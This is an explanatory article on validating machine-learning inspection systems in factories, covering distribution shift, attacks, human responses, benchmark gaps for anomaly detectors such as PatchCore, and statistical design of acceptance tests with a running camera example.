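# Validating machine learning for changing conditions, security breaches and human interaction after deployment

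## What a test result says, and what can make it expire

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules by hand. To build a camera system that inspects parts on a production line, engineers collect photographs of parts, label each one good or defective, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Validation means gathering evidence that the finished system performs well enough for its intended use in its intended setting. Engineers collect most of that evidence before the system is deployed, or put to real use. The factory keeps changing afterwards, and some, but not all, of those changes invalidate the evidence.

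Engineers split their labelled examples into training data and test data before training starts. The model learns only from the training data. Engineers hold back the test data until the model is finished, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Many teams keep a third set for choosing settings that training does not fix, such as the size of the model. The EU's AI Act calls this third set "validation data" and reserves "testing data" for an independent check of expected performance before the system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). Engineers have already tuned the model to the validation data, so a good score on those examples is weak evidence for validation in the wider sense of the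 word.

The Act also defines a system's intended purpose partly by the "specific context and conditions of use" that its provider states. For an inspection camera, these conditions would cover the range of products, the lighting, the camera and its mounting, and the people who load the line.

### The inspection camera

If a factory line makes 10,000 parts a day and 1% are defective, it makes 100 defective parts and 9,900 good ones. The factory allows its inspection camera to miss at most 2% of the defective parts (the miss rate) and reject at most 5% of the good ones (the false reject rate). A camera at both limits would let 2 defective parts through each day and throw out 495 good ones. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because a camera that passed every part would be right 99% of the time without catching any defects, so the factory needs both rates.

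In the lab, under ordinary light, the camera missed 5 of 500 defective parts, a miss rate of 1%, which is half the limit. If that rate carries over to the line, about one defective part a day will get through. The lab used far more defective parts than the line makes in a day, but that doesn't by itself distort the miss rate, which is calculated from defective parts only. Whether the rate carries over depends on how closely the 500 parts and the lab lighting match the defective parts and lighting the camera will later be used with.

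### The assumption that connects the lab to the line

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a test as a measuring instrument and distinguish the number it produces from the quantity that people want to know. The number is the empirical error, the average error of a model $f$ on $n$ test cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is the true state of the part, and $\ell$ is 1 when the camera is wrong and 0 when it is right. Over the 500 defective parts, the average of $\ell$ is 5/500. People want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over the whole population of cases. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes it as the error one would see on an endless stream of further examples from the same source.

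For the first number to stand in for the second, Freiesleben and Zezulka require three things:

- The test data are independent of the model. Two photographs of the same part, one in the training data and one in the test data, would break this condition, a fault known as data leakage.
- The test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".
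- There are enough cases for the average to settle down.

The i.i.d. condition is the easiest one for factories to violate. Suppose the lab collected all 500 defective parts on a single night, when one broken tool left the same gouge in each. The cases are then near copies, and they carry much less information than 500 independent cases would. Or suppose the lab photographed every part under one lamp, but the production line stands beside a window. The cases may be independent, but they come from a different distribution than the images later taken on the line.

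Under this assumption, a model can also succeed by relying on a coincidence. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that when training and test data come from the same distribution, every correlation in the training data reappears in the test data, whether or not it reflects a cause. If most cracked parts in the lab came from a supplier whose metal is slightly dull, a model could score well by detecting dullness, and its score would be correct for as long as the coincidence lasted. A model that had learned to find cracks might get the same score, so the test result would not show which of the two had been learned. This is one reason to be wary of near-perfect results on public collections of factory images, where, as *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) notes, models compete for scores above 99.9%.

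*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) states the assumption as a testable statistical hypothesis, that the distribution of cases in the benchmark equals the distribution in deployment ($P_{\mathcal{B}} = P_{\mathcal{D}}$). In its motivating medical example, language models reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. Testing the hypothesis takes much less data than a full benchmark, so a factory could begin by comparing a modest number of live photographs with its lab photographs. The factory would still be assuming that the parts the lab labels "defective" are the ones that later fail in customers' hands, which only data on outcomes can test.

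### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the statistical make-up of the test data and that of the data met in use. Write $p(x, y)$ for the probability of meeting photograph $x$ together with true state $y$. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The usual classification, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets it out, replaces one factor and holds its partner fixed.

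**Input shift** (covariate shift) changes $p(x)$, how often each kind of photograph occurs, but not $p(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given photograph. The standard factory example is a change in lighting. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot in which glare and shadow interfered with the defect detector, and the engineers had to rearrange the lamps, fit a polarising lens and retrain on photographs taken under the new light. Most of the remaining errors were false rejects of the white version of the product, whose lit button icons looked like surface flaws. If white units made up a larger share of orders, the false reject rate would presumably rise, even though the definition of a defect had not changed.

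A model can get worse even when every right answer has stayed the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that only a classifier that already makes the best possible decision for every input is safe from this, and that real ones are good in some regions and poor in others. Suppose that 400 of the lab's 500 defective parts had a matt finish and the camera missed 2 of them (0.5%), while 100 were glossy and it missed 3 (3%). The total is still 5 in 500, or 1%. If glossy parts then become 80% of the defective ones, the miss rate rises to $0.2 \times 0.5\% + 0.8 \times 3\% = 2.5\%$, which is over the limit even though the model and the standard of quality haven't changed.

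**Prevalence shift** (label shift) changes $p(y)$, how common each true class is, but not $p(x \mid y)$, how defective and good parts look. Say a mould wears and the defective share rises from 1% to 3%. The camera still misses 1% of defective parts, but there are now 300 of them a day, so three get through instead of one. With a false reject rate of 5%, the share of flagged parts that are defective also rises, from about one in six to more than one in three. The miss rate measured in the lab therefore still holds after a pure prevalence shift, but figures that depend on the mix of parts do not. In a real factory the shift may not be pure, because a worn mould may well produce a new kind of flaw, which changes $p(x \mid y)$ as well.

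**Concept shift** changes $p(y \mid x)$ itself. If a customer tightens the tolerance for scratches, a part that was good on Monday can be defective on Tuesday, even though its photograph is identical. The lab measured its 1% result against labels that are no longer correct.

Concept shift can also arise from something the model never observes. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, describe a model that estimated a forging machine's time to failure from the number and shape of the parts the machine handled. The estimates were good at first but deteriorated after a change of supplier brought slightly different raw material, which put higher loads on the machine. The machine now failed sooner for the same number and shape of parts, but the model's inputs included neither the material nor the load. *Binary Quantification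 and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

Real changes are not always easy to classify as input shift or concept shift. In a carpet factory, according to *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026), yarn lots, dye batches and patterns keep changing, so what counts as "normal" drifts. Suppose inspectors accept a darker dye batch. If they would have rejected that shade last month, the right answer for the same photograph has changed, which is a concept shift. If they would have accepted it, the photograph is just one that used to be rare, which is an input shift. The difference matters in practice because old labels remain usable after an input shift but may be wrong after a concept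 shift. Many authors do not separate the two clearly. For example, *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) uses "concept drift" for any change in $p(x, y)$.

Their list of causes, a good guide to what a factory should expect, includes tool wear, new materials, upstream processes, the season, the time of day, recalibrated sensors and differences in how operators work. Many of these changes are slow. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), existing tests of adaptive inspection systems jump from one product to another, such as from bottles to cables, whereas a real system inspects one product whose normal appearance changes gradually. The accuracy of every algorithm Jourdan and colleagues tried fell over 36 months of industrial sensor data, and they conclude that a fixed test set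 can't guarantee continued performance.

### Attackers

An attacker tries to cause errors, either by looking for inputs on which the model fails or by altering the system. One could describe an attack as a distribution shift, but that description leaves out the intent, which distinguishes an attack from a change such as dimming lamps that affect a camera.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) is an early account of how an attacker breaks both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker picks unusual ones, such as a stop sign altered so that a vision model misreads it. They are no longer independent either, because an attacker who has found one input that works can send it repeatedly. If a supplier discovers a polish that hides a particular crack from the camera, all of its parts with that crack may pass. The lab's 1%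 doesn't apply to those parts, because it is an average over ordinary defective parts. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) concludes more generally that methods that estimate performance by resampling design-stage data cannot serve as a security evaluation, because they assume that later data will look the same.

Attackers can also manipulate the training data or the model without touching the inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) from the US standards agency NIST, covers all three kinds of attack at every stage from design to deployment. Brintrup and colleagues describe a case involving a vision system that counts stock between production steps. Attackers exploit a security weakness to feed it bad data, which trains it to misclassify objects. The company notices only when its inventory software orders parts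 that are already on the shelf. In a case like this, $p(x, y)$ may not have changed, but $f$ has, so the old test result is for a model that is no longer in use.

### People who respond to the system

Distribution shift usually comes from outside a model, but using the model can also cause it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this finding, applicants have a reason to buy Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

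Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the theory of such effects. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\phi$ be whatever was in place when the lab collected its data. The error of the new model in use then splits into two terms:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

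A test before deployment estimates the first term. It cannot measure the expression in brackets, which is the model's effect on its own data, because the test data were collected before the model was deployed.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that these effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. They can also occur with an inspection camera, because the workers around it respond to its predictions even though cracks do not. Suppose the people loading the line used to set aside parts with obvious cracks, which helped keep the defective share at 1%. With a camera downstream, they may stop doing so, and the share rises. Or, tired of false rejects, they may learn to turn each part so that the camera doesn't reject it, which leaves some scratches facing away from the lens. Brintrup and colleagues describe a related case in which a company asked operators to record the reason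 for each stoppage. The operators almost never chose "operator error", and tended to enter "random stoppage" because the form took time. A model trained on those records would have learned how operators filled in the form.

The usual remedy for shift is to retrain on fresh data, which is less straightforward when each new model changes the data again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, roughly, the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which the neural networks usually used to process images do not have. The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, however long it has been running, but workers' habits on a shop floor may take months to form.

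### The questions for manufacturing

Brintrup and colleagues include these problems in an agenda of 38 questions for manufacturing researchers, built on 22 illustrative cases. Question 27 is how test environments can meaningfully capture the randomness of a factory, and question 16 is how adversarial attacks on machine learning can occur in manufacturing and how to prevent them. The paper does not settle the questions, and its cases show how failures can happen but not how often they do.

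In an interview study by Kumar and colleagues, industry practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models, and some security analysts wrongly assumed that the common software platforms were secure by default. Randomness is hard to test for because engineers often use simulations, which are cheaper and safer but contain only what their designers thought to include. Trials on site have the same limitation to a lesser degree. In one of the 22 cases, a company buys cleaning robots for its warehouse from a provider with a good record elsewhere. The provider observes the robots on site for a period, and the pilot seems successful. Then the cleaning materials change, a robot takes a shortcut through an area where a chemical process is under way, and a fire starts.

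## How much performance is lost between the laboratory and the factory

Published estimates of the loss range from under two percentage points to a drop so large that the detector does no better than chance. The estimates vary partly because some models tolerate change much better than others, and partly because of how researchers measure the loss. Many studies compare scores on two completely different sets of photographs, so if the second set shows a product that is harder to inspect, the lower score looks like a loss of performance. Most of the measurements concern inspection cameras, because public collections of photographs make it easy to run the same model under several conditions.

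### From 99.9% to 88%

Defective parts are rare, so most research on inspection cameras concerns anomaly detectors, which learn from photographs of good parts only. A detector gives each new photograph a score for how unusual it looks, and engineers choose a threshold above which the camera rejects the part. PatchCore, a widely used detector from 2022, uses a neural network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The network turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, and PatchCore stores the lists from good parts. For each patch of a new photograph, it then finds the closest stored list. If any patch has no close match, the photograph gets a high score.

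Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defective parts caught against the share of good parts falsely rejected, as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen good one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{defective}}) > s(X_{\text{good}})\big)$$

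A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and a coin toss has 50%.

The usual test for defect detectors is MVTec AD, a public dataset from 2019 whose makers damaged the objects by hand in a laboratory. Several papers report an AUROC above 99.9% on it. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva and colleagues from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel ran eight detectors on other datasets, including VAD, which has 5,000 photographs of one product from a real production line, with more than 20 types of defect. PatchCore did best on VAD, with an AUROC of 88.0%. GLASS, whose published score on MVTec AD is above 99.9%, got 79.2%. Outside MVTec AD, the newer detectors often did worse than the older ones, which suggests that researchers had been tuning their designs to that dataset.

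An AUROC of 88% is an average over all thresholds, but a factory has to pick one. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also report an industry measure called PG2 ("Presorted Good at 2%"), which is the share of good parts the detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones. PatchCore's PG2 on VAD was 16.5%.

The factory in the running example also allows a miss rate of 2%. With a PG2 of 16.5%, its camera would falsely reject about 8,270 of the 9,900 good parts made each day, far above the limit of 495. Staff would have to check most of the day's output by hand, the job the factory bought the camera to do. To meet both limits, the camera would need a PG2 of at least 95%. No detector in the study averaged that on any of the eight datasets in the main comparison. The highest average was 82.8%, on a set of metal parts.

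AUROC and PG2 can be this far apart because PG2 depends heavily on the defects that are hardest to detect. Suppose a detector perfectly separates 90% of defective parts from good ones but can't detect the flaws in the other 10%, so those parts get the same spread of scores as good parts. Its AUROC is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%$. To miss only 2% of all defective parts, the detector can pass only a fifth of the parts whose flaws it can't detect. The threshold that does this also passes only a fifth of the good parts, so PG2 is 20%.

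Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. MMR's AUROC on VAD, 87.6%, was slightly below PatchCore's, but its PG2 was much better, at 27.6%. Training on real defects did not solve the problem either. DevNet, which learned from 1,000 photographs of defective parts as well as from good ones, reached an AUROC of 89.0% but a PG2 of only 12.5%.

Some of the fall from 99.9% has nothing to do with production data. The 99.9% figures come from other papers, and Baitieva and colleagues point out that many authors in this field report whichever stage of training scored best on the test data. They instead fixed the length of training in advance. In a separate experiment on VAD, using a small validation set to decide when to stop training raised the score of a detector called SimpleNet from 68.4% after full training to 82.5%. The main results also use photographs shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels,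 in which a fine scratch may disappear. At 512 by 512, PatchCore's PG2 on VAD rose to 21.0%, still far too low for the factory in the example.

### The same parts under disturbed conditions

Measuring the effect of a change in conditions requires keeping the parts and the models fixed. Baitieva and colleagues did this by adding disturbances to the test photographs in three datasets. A program chose one or two kinds of disturbance at random for each photograph. It could imitate a poor or moving camera with blur or noise, different lighting with shadows or altered colour and brightness, or a displaced camera by rotating, cropping or skewing the picture.

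The second experiment used AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades for which the photographers changed the background, lighting and camera angle while shooting. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors in both experiments.

| Detector | Three datasets, undisturbed | Same datasets, synthetic disturbances | Engine blades, usual conditions | Engine blades, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
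| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

Under the synthetic disturbances, PatchCore lost 17 points and RD4AD lost 42, which left RD4AD slightly worse than chance. RD4AD's PG2 fell from 44.7% to 2.0%. The likely reason is that an anomaly detector reacts to any small departure from its training photographs, whether a shadow or a crack. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore lost less because it ignores the first layer of its neural network. Early layers tend to respond to fine local detail, including noise.

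Three of the four detectors lost much less on the engine blades, and PatchCore lost only 1.6 points. I would give these results more weight if the only difference were whether the changes were real or simulated, but PatchCore started at 71.9%, so its score had less room to fall.

The figure also averages over background, lighting and camera angle, which can hide a large loss from one of them. The synthetic figures may instead overstate the loss, because the programmers chose how severe the disturbances were. For instance, brightness could drop by half, which staff on a real line might well notice.

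AUROC can also fail to show a loss in performance. If a dimming lamp raises every part's score by the same amount, the parts keep their order and AUROC doesn't change, but a camera with a fixed threshold would start to reject good parts.

### Why gaps between datasets overstate shift

In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) cite a typical comparison, in which PatchCore scores 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on the engine blades. They warn that such gaps mix distribution shift with differences in products, defects, image geometry and overall difficulty. As a rough guide, the table above shows that PatchCore scored only 71.9% on the blades before the conditions changed, so nearly all of the 28-point gap was already there. However, they also report that performance within the blade dataset drops substantially when the camera angle changes.

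The choice of software and test procedure can affect measured performance as much as changed conditions do. Han and colleagues measured 64.1% for PatchCore on the blades in their own experiments, 7 points below the figure they cite. That difference is several times the 1.6 points that PatchCore lost to changed conditions in the table.

In a larger study of camera angle and lighting, *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings. Dinomaly, a detector with an AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD, scored 81.3% on single photographs from the new set. The same caution applies to this 18-point drop. The objects were also new, and their defects took up less of the picture, so angle and lighting can't account for all of it.

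In one respect, that test was easier than inspection in a factory. Cao and colleagues left out about a quarter of the photographs of defective objects because a separate model trained to find the defects could not reliably locate them. On a production line, those objects would count as misses. A scratch that shows under direct light may vanish under diffuse light, and even a better detector can't find a defect that the camera did not record.

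*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the objects, defects and data splits of MVTec AD and replaced only the backgrounds. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points. This is a fair estimate of how much one kind of shift can reduce performance by itself, although many factories could avoid this shift by keeping the background behind the part constant.

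### Lighting in the newer tests

By 2025 the leading detectors often differed by less than one percentage point on the older datasets, so *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one. It has more than 8,000 photographs of eight products, including cans, glass vials, fabric and wall plugs. The software company MVTec keeps the correct answers for two of the test sets secret. One uses the regular lighting and the other shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so the difference between a detector's two scores is the loss from lighting alone.

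The score is a pixel-level F1, which measures how well the detector outlines each flaw. Precision $P$ is the share of the pixels marked as defective that really are defective, and recall $R$ is the share of the defective pixels that the detector marks. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a 2026 competition on this dataset. The method works much like PatchCore but uses a newer neural network, and it varies the brightness of its training photographs by up to 20% in either direction to prepare for changes in lighting. It scored 57.4% under the regular lighting and 54.4% under the mixed lighting, a loss of 3 points. The previous year's best entry scored 53.8% and 51.4%.

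Earlier detectors could lose far more. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes SuperADD's predecessor, reports that the detector MSFlow lost 51.1% of its score on another measure of outlining when the lighting varied. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports losses of 0.15 to 6.72 points of AUROC, depending on the lighting.

Changes in lighting now lower a good detector's score only slightly on average, but the score is still low under familiar lighting. Testing a factory's camera under new lamps may therefore address the smaller problem, because the camera may fail to detect some flaws in the factory's products even in good light. On cans, for example, SuperADD scored 11.6% under regular lighting and 0.4% under mixed lighting, and Roming and colleagues report that it often missed very thin scratches on the metal. On rice, mixed lighting made almost no difference.

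A pixel-level F1 of 57% does not imply a miss rate of 43%, however. A detector that marks half of every scratch has a pixel recall of 50%, yet it could reject every scratched part. Another might outline large flaws perfectly but overlook every hairline crack, and so miss few defective pixels but many defective parts. The factory would have to measure its miss rate and false reject rate separately.

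The 3-point loss also came from a change that everyone expected. The competition rules announced that lighting would vary, and the public part of the dataset includes labelled examples of every lighting condition. A detector prepared for darker and brighter photographs may do much worse after a change it wasn't prepared for, such as a dirty lens.

### What eight local photographs can recover

Scores for whole photographs on MVTec AD 2 are low too. Han and colleagues measured an AUROC of 68.7% for PatchCore, and raised it to 83.6% with a correction that needs only eight photographs of parts known to be good, taken from the batch the camera is about to inspect. For each position in the picture, the correction finds how the eight photographs differ, treats those differences as harmless variation, and removes them from PatchCore's description of every part before PatchCore computes a score.

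The correction raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 13.8 points across MVTec AD 2 and the engine blades. It made little difference on two datasets without a deliberate shift, which suggests that most of the gain came from undoing the shift. The gain varied between detectors. On the blades, PatchCore gained only 2.2 points, while SubspaceAD gained 14.5, rising from 73.6% to 88.1%.

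A factory should probably expect less than these averages, because Han and colleagues drew the eight photographs from the test set itself, where the same physical scene can appear under several kinds of lighting. When they removed every photograph of the scenes they had used for the correction, the gains shrank, though most affected detectors still improved. The correction may also erase signs of a real defect that resemble the ordinary differences between good parts. Still, eight photographs take little effort to collect, and a factory could test the correction on its own defective parts before relying on it.

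### Changes that the laboratory did not include

Datasets contain the changes that their makers thought of, but *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a development team had not prepared for. Engineers from Siemens and their partners built a robot to sew denim shorts. Fabric is hard for robots to handle, so the engineers stiffened it with a substance that washes out later. Their first sewing strategy was open-loop, meaning that the robot followed a planned path without correcting it. The strategy had worked in the laboratory and in a digital twin, a computer model of the robot's workplace.

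On the factory floor, changes in humidity altered the material, even within a single production lot. Pieces curled and deformed, which interfered with gripping and sewing. The digital twin had helped the engineers check factors such as reach, clearance and cycle time, but a model can be accurate on all of these without accounting for humidity. For the second deployment, the team added cameras and software that adjusted the grip, aligned the pieces and corrected the seam during sewing.

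The robot succeeded in 90% of trials in both deployments, with 70 trials in the first and 50 in the second. These figures don't show how much the humidity lowered the success rate or how much the correction raised it, because Narayanan and colleagues give no laboratory success rate for comparison and the second deployment involved a harder job, sewing the seams that give the shorts their three-dimensional shape. The case is good evidence that an unplanned change can make a validated strategy fail, but it doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

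Some changes are too slow for a short laboratory test to catch. In the 2021 study by Jourdan and colleagues, every model lost accuracy over 36 months. The models identified which of six gases was present from the readings of 16 sensors on an industrial test rig. The researchers trained them on a random half of the data from the first 10 months and tested them on the other half, much as a laboratory would. The loss appeared only when they tested the same models on the remaining 26 months. The data are not enough to determine how much of the loss came from ageing sensors and how much from other changes around the rig.

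Jourdan and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. In the first 10 months, the two matched well, so predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Later, confidence and accuracy diverged for most of the models, though least for random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. A factory that relied on a model's confidence to detect falling accuracy could therefore detect it late or not at all. In his later dissertation, *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (2024), Jourdan found that changed operating conditions also degraded a model that monitored the wear of milling tools. He notes that such losses are not obvious to the people running the machines.

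## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

People can notice that an inspection camera has become worse only if the factory has written down how well it should work. "The camera works" is too vague, because no test result would contradict it. A claim that can fail states the conditions it covers, the unit it counts, the error limits, the confidence required and the period for which it holds. For the factory in the running example, it might read:

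> At station 4, under the line's lamps, the camera misses at most 2% of defective parts and rejects at most 5% of good ones, in both matt and glossy finish. The factory counts whole parts and requires 95% confidence for each limit. The claim is valid for six months, or until someone changes the model, the camera, the lamps or the definition of a defect.

The unit matters because many systems take several photographs of each part. A camera that photographs a part from ten sides could classify nine of the photographs correctly and still accept a cracked part. The confidence level limits the risk of approving a bad camera. At 95% confidence, a camera whose true miss rate is 2% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

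The factory should settle all of this before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that measures 2.1% will be tempted to decide that 2.5% is acceptable. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) makes deciding in advance a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The German engineering association VDI publishes a standard for acceptance tests of cameras that sort parts into classes, with a worked example of calculating the sample size and acceptance limit. According to its distributor, DIN Media (2020), the standard helps buyers and suppliers choose and specify a procedure.

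### Deriving the limits from costs

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. As Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, put it, a false reject wastes a good product, while a missed defect may travel further through production. Suppose a missed defect costs the factory $500 in returns and replacements, and a false reject costs $2 because a worker has to look at the part again. At the line's 100 defective and 9,900 good parts a day, a miss rate of $m$ and a false reject rate of $f$ cost the factory, in dollars per day:

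$$100 \times 500\,m + 9{,}900 \times 2\,f = 50{,}000\,m + 19{,}800\,f$$

Suppose also that the camera saves money over manual inspection as long as its errors cost less than $2,000 a day. If the factory splits that budget evenly, misses and false rejects may each cost $1,000 a day, which limits misses to 2% and false rejects to about 5%.

The factory could limit only the total cost instead of splitting the budget evenly. A camera that missed 3.5% of defective parts and rejected 1% of good ones would cost $1,948 a day, which is within the budget but breaks the 2% limit on misses. If the estimate of $500 per missed defect is accurate, that camera is good enough. If a missed defect could injure someone, the $500 is a guess at the average of many cheap returns and a few very expensive accidents, and a separate limit on misses is safer. Lonkar similarly argues for separate limits on critical errors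 because a strong overall score can hide them.

Choosing between two cameras requires less information, because only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false reject matters. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of power-line inspection by drone, calculates the ratio at which the better choice changes from one model to the other. Suppose camera A misses 1% of defective parts and falsely rejects 7% of good ones, while camera B misses 2% and falsely rejects 4%. B lets through one more defective part a day but makes 297 fewer false rejects, so A is cheaper only if a miss costs more than 297 times as much as a false reject. In this factory the ratio is 250, so B is slightly cheaper.

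The same study also includes a penalty for every case a model refers to a person. Without it, a camera that referred every part to a worker would make no errors and receive no penalty.

Limits derived from costs also depend on the share of defective parts. If a worn mould raised that share from 1% to 3%, keeping the cost of misses at $1,000 a day would require a miss rate of 0.67%.

### Five misses in 500

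The lab's 5 misses in 500 are half the 2% limit, but they don't show that the true miss rate is below it. A camera with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would miss 10 parts in 500 on average, but by luck it would miss 5 or fewer about 6.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% risk the factory accepts.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate $p$ at which five or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

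$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{500}{k}p^k(1-p)^{500-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 2.1%, just over the limit. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial formula directly. The bell-curve approximation is inaccurate when there are so few misses.

With four misses the bound would have been 1.8%, so the pass mark for 500 defective parts is at most four misses. A camera with a true miss rate of 1%, half the allowed rate, would pass this test only 44% of the time. If the test used about 910 defective parts and allowed 11 misses, the same camera would pass about 80% of the time. The chance that a good system passes is called the test's power, and a supplier should ask about it before agreeing to a test.

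*Dive into Deep Learning* explains that estimating an error rate twice as precisely takes four times as many test cases. For a miss rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.44 percentage points with 500 defective parts, and halving it would take 2,000 defective parts.

Showing that a camera's miss rate is below 2% takes the fewest defective parts if the pass mark allows no misses. A camera with a true miss rate of 2% gets $n$ defective parts in a row right with probability $0.98^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 149$, so the test needs 149 defective parts for 95% confidence. It would need 35 for 50% confidence and 228 for 99%. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components.

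The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an error. It works because $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports an inspection system that caught all 104 defective components in its test. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.9% (the exact bound is 2.8%), so this result would not meet the 2% limit. The system also falsely rejected 10.9% of good components.

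A test that allows no misses has very low power. A camera with a true miss rate of 1% would pass such a test on 149 defective parts only 22% of the time. The factory also can't start with 149 parts and extend the test to 500 if the camera misses one, because that gives a bad camera a second chance to pass. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data and suit trials on a live line.

Suppliers can undermine the calculation too. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass. A supplier who has the test parts can lower the camera's threshold until it misses none of them. Even if every attempt uses fresh parts, a supplier who submits ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 2%, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through the 149-part test. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test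 and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, recommend an assessment team independent of the developers. Such a team could also keep the test parts and count the attempts.

The false reject limit is easier to test because good parts are plentiful. The camera passes if it rejects no more than 38 of 1,000 good parts. Defective parts are scarce because, as Sapoutzoglou and colleagues note, manufacturers optimise the process to avoid making them. If 1% of parts are defective, finding 149 defective parts in ordinary output means checking about 14,900 parts by a trusted method.

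### Parts from the same batch

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but the camera's results for parts from the same batch tend to be right or wrong together. Lonkar gives the same warning about invoices from one supplier and pages from one document.

Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-batch correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if results from the same batch are no more alike than results from different batches, and 1 if the camera always gets a whole batch right or a whole batch wrong. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result. The sum of $m$ results from one batch has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$:

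$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is the variance divided by what it would be if the parts were independent.

Suppose the 500 defective parts came from 25 batches of 20, with a within-batch correlation of 0.2. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, so the 500 parts give about as much information as $500/4.8 \approx 104$ independent ones. Five misses in 500 are then equivalent to roughly one in 104, and the upper bound rises from 2.1% to about 4.5%, more than twice the limit.

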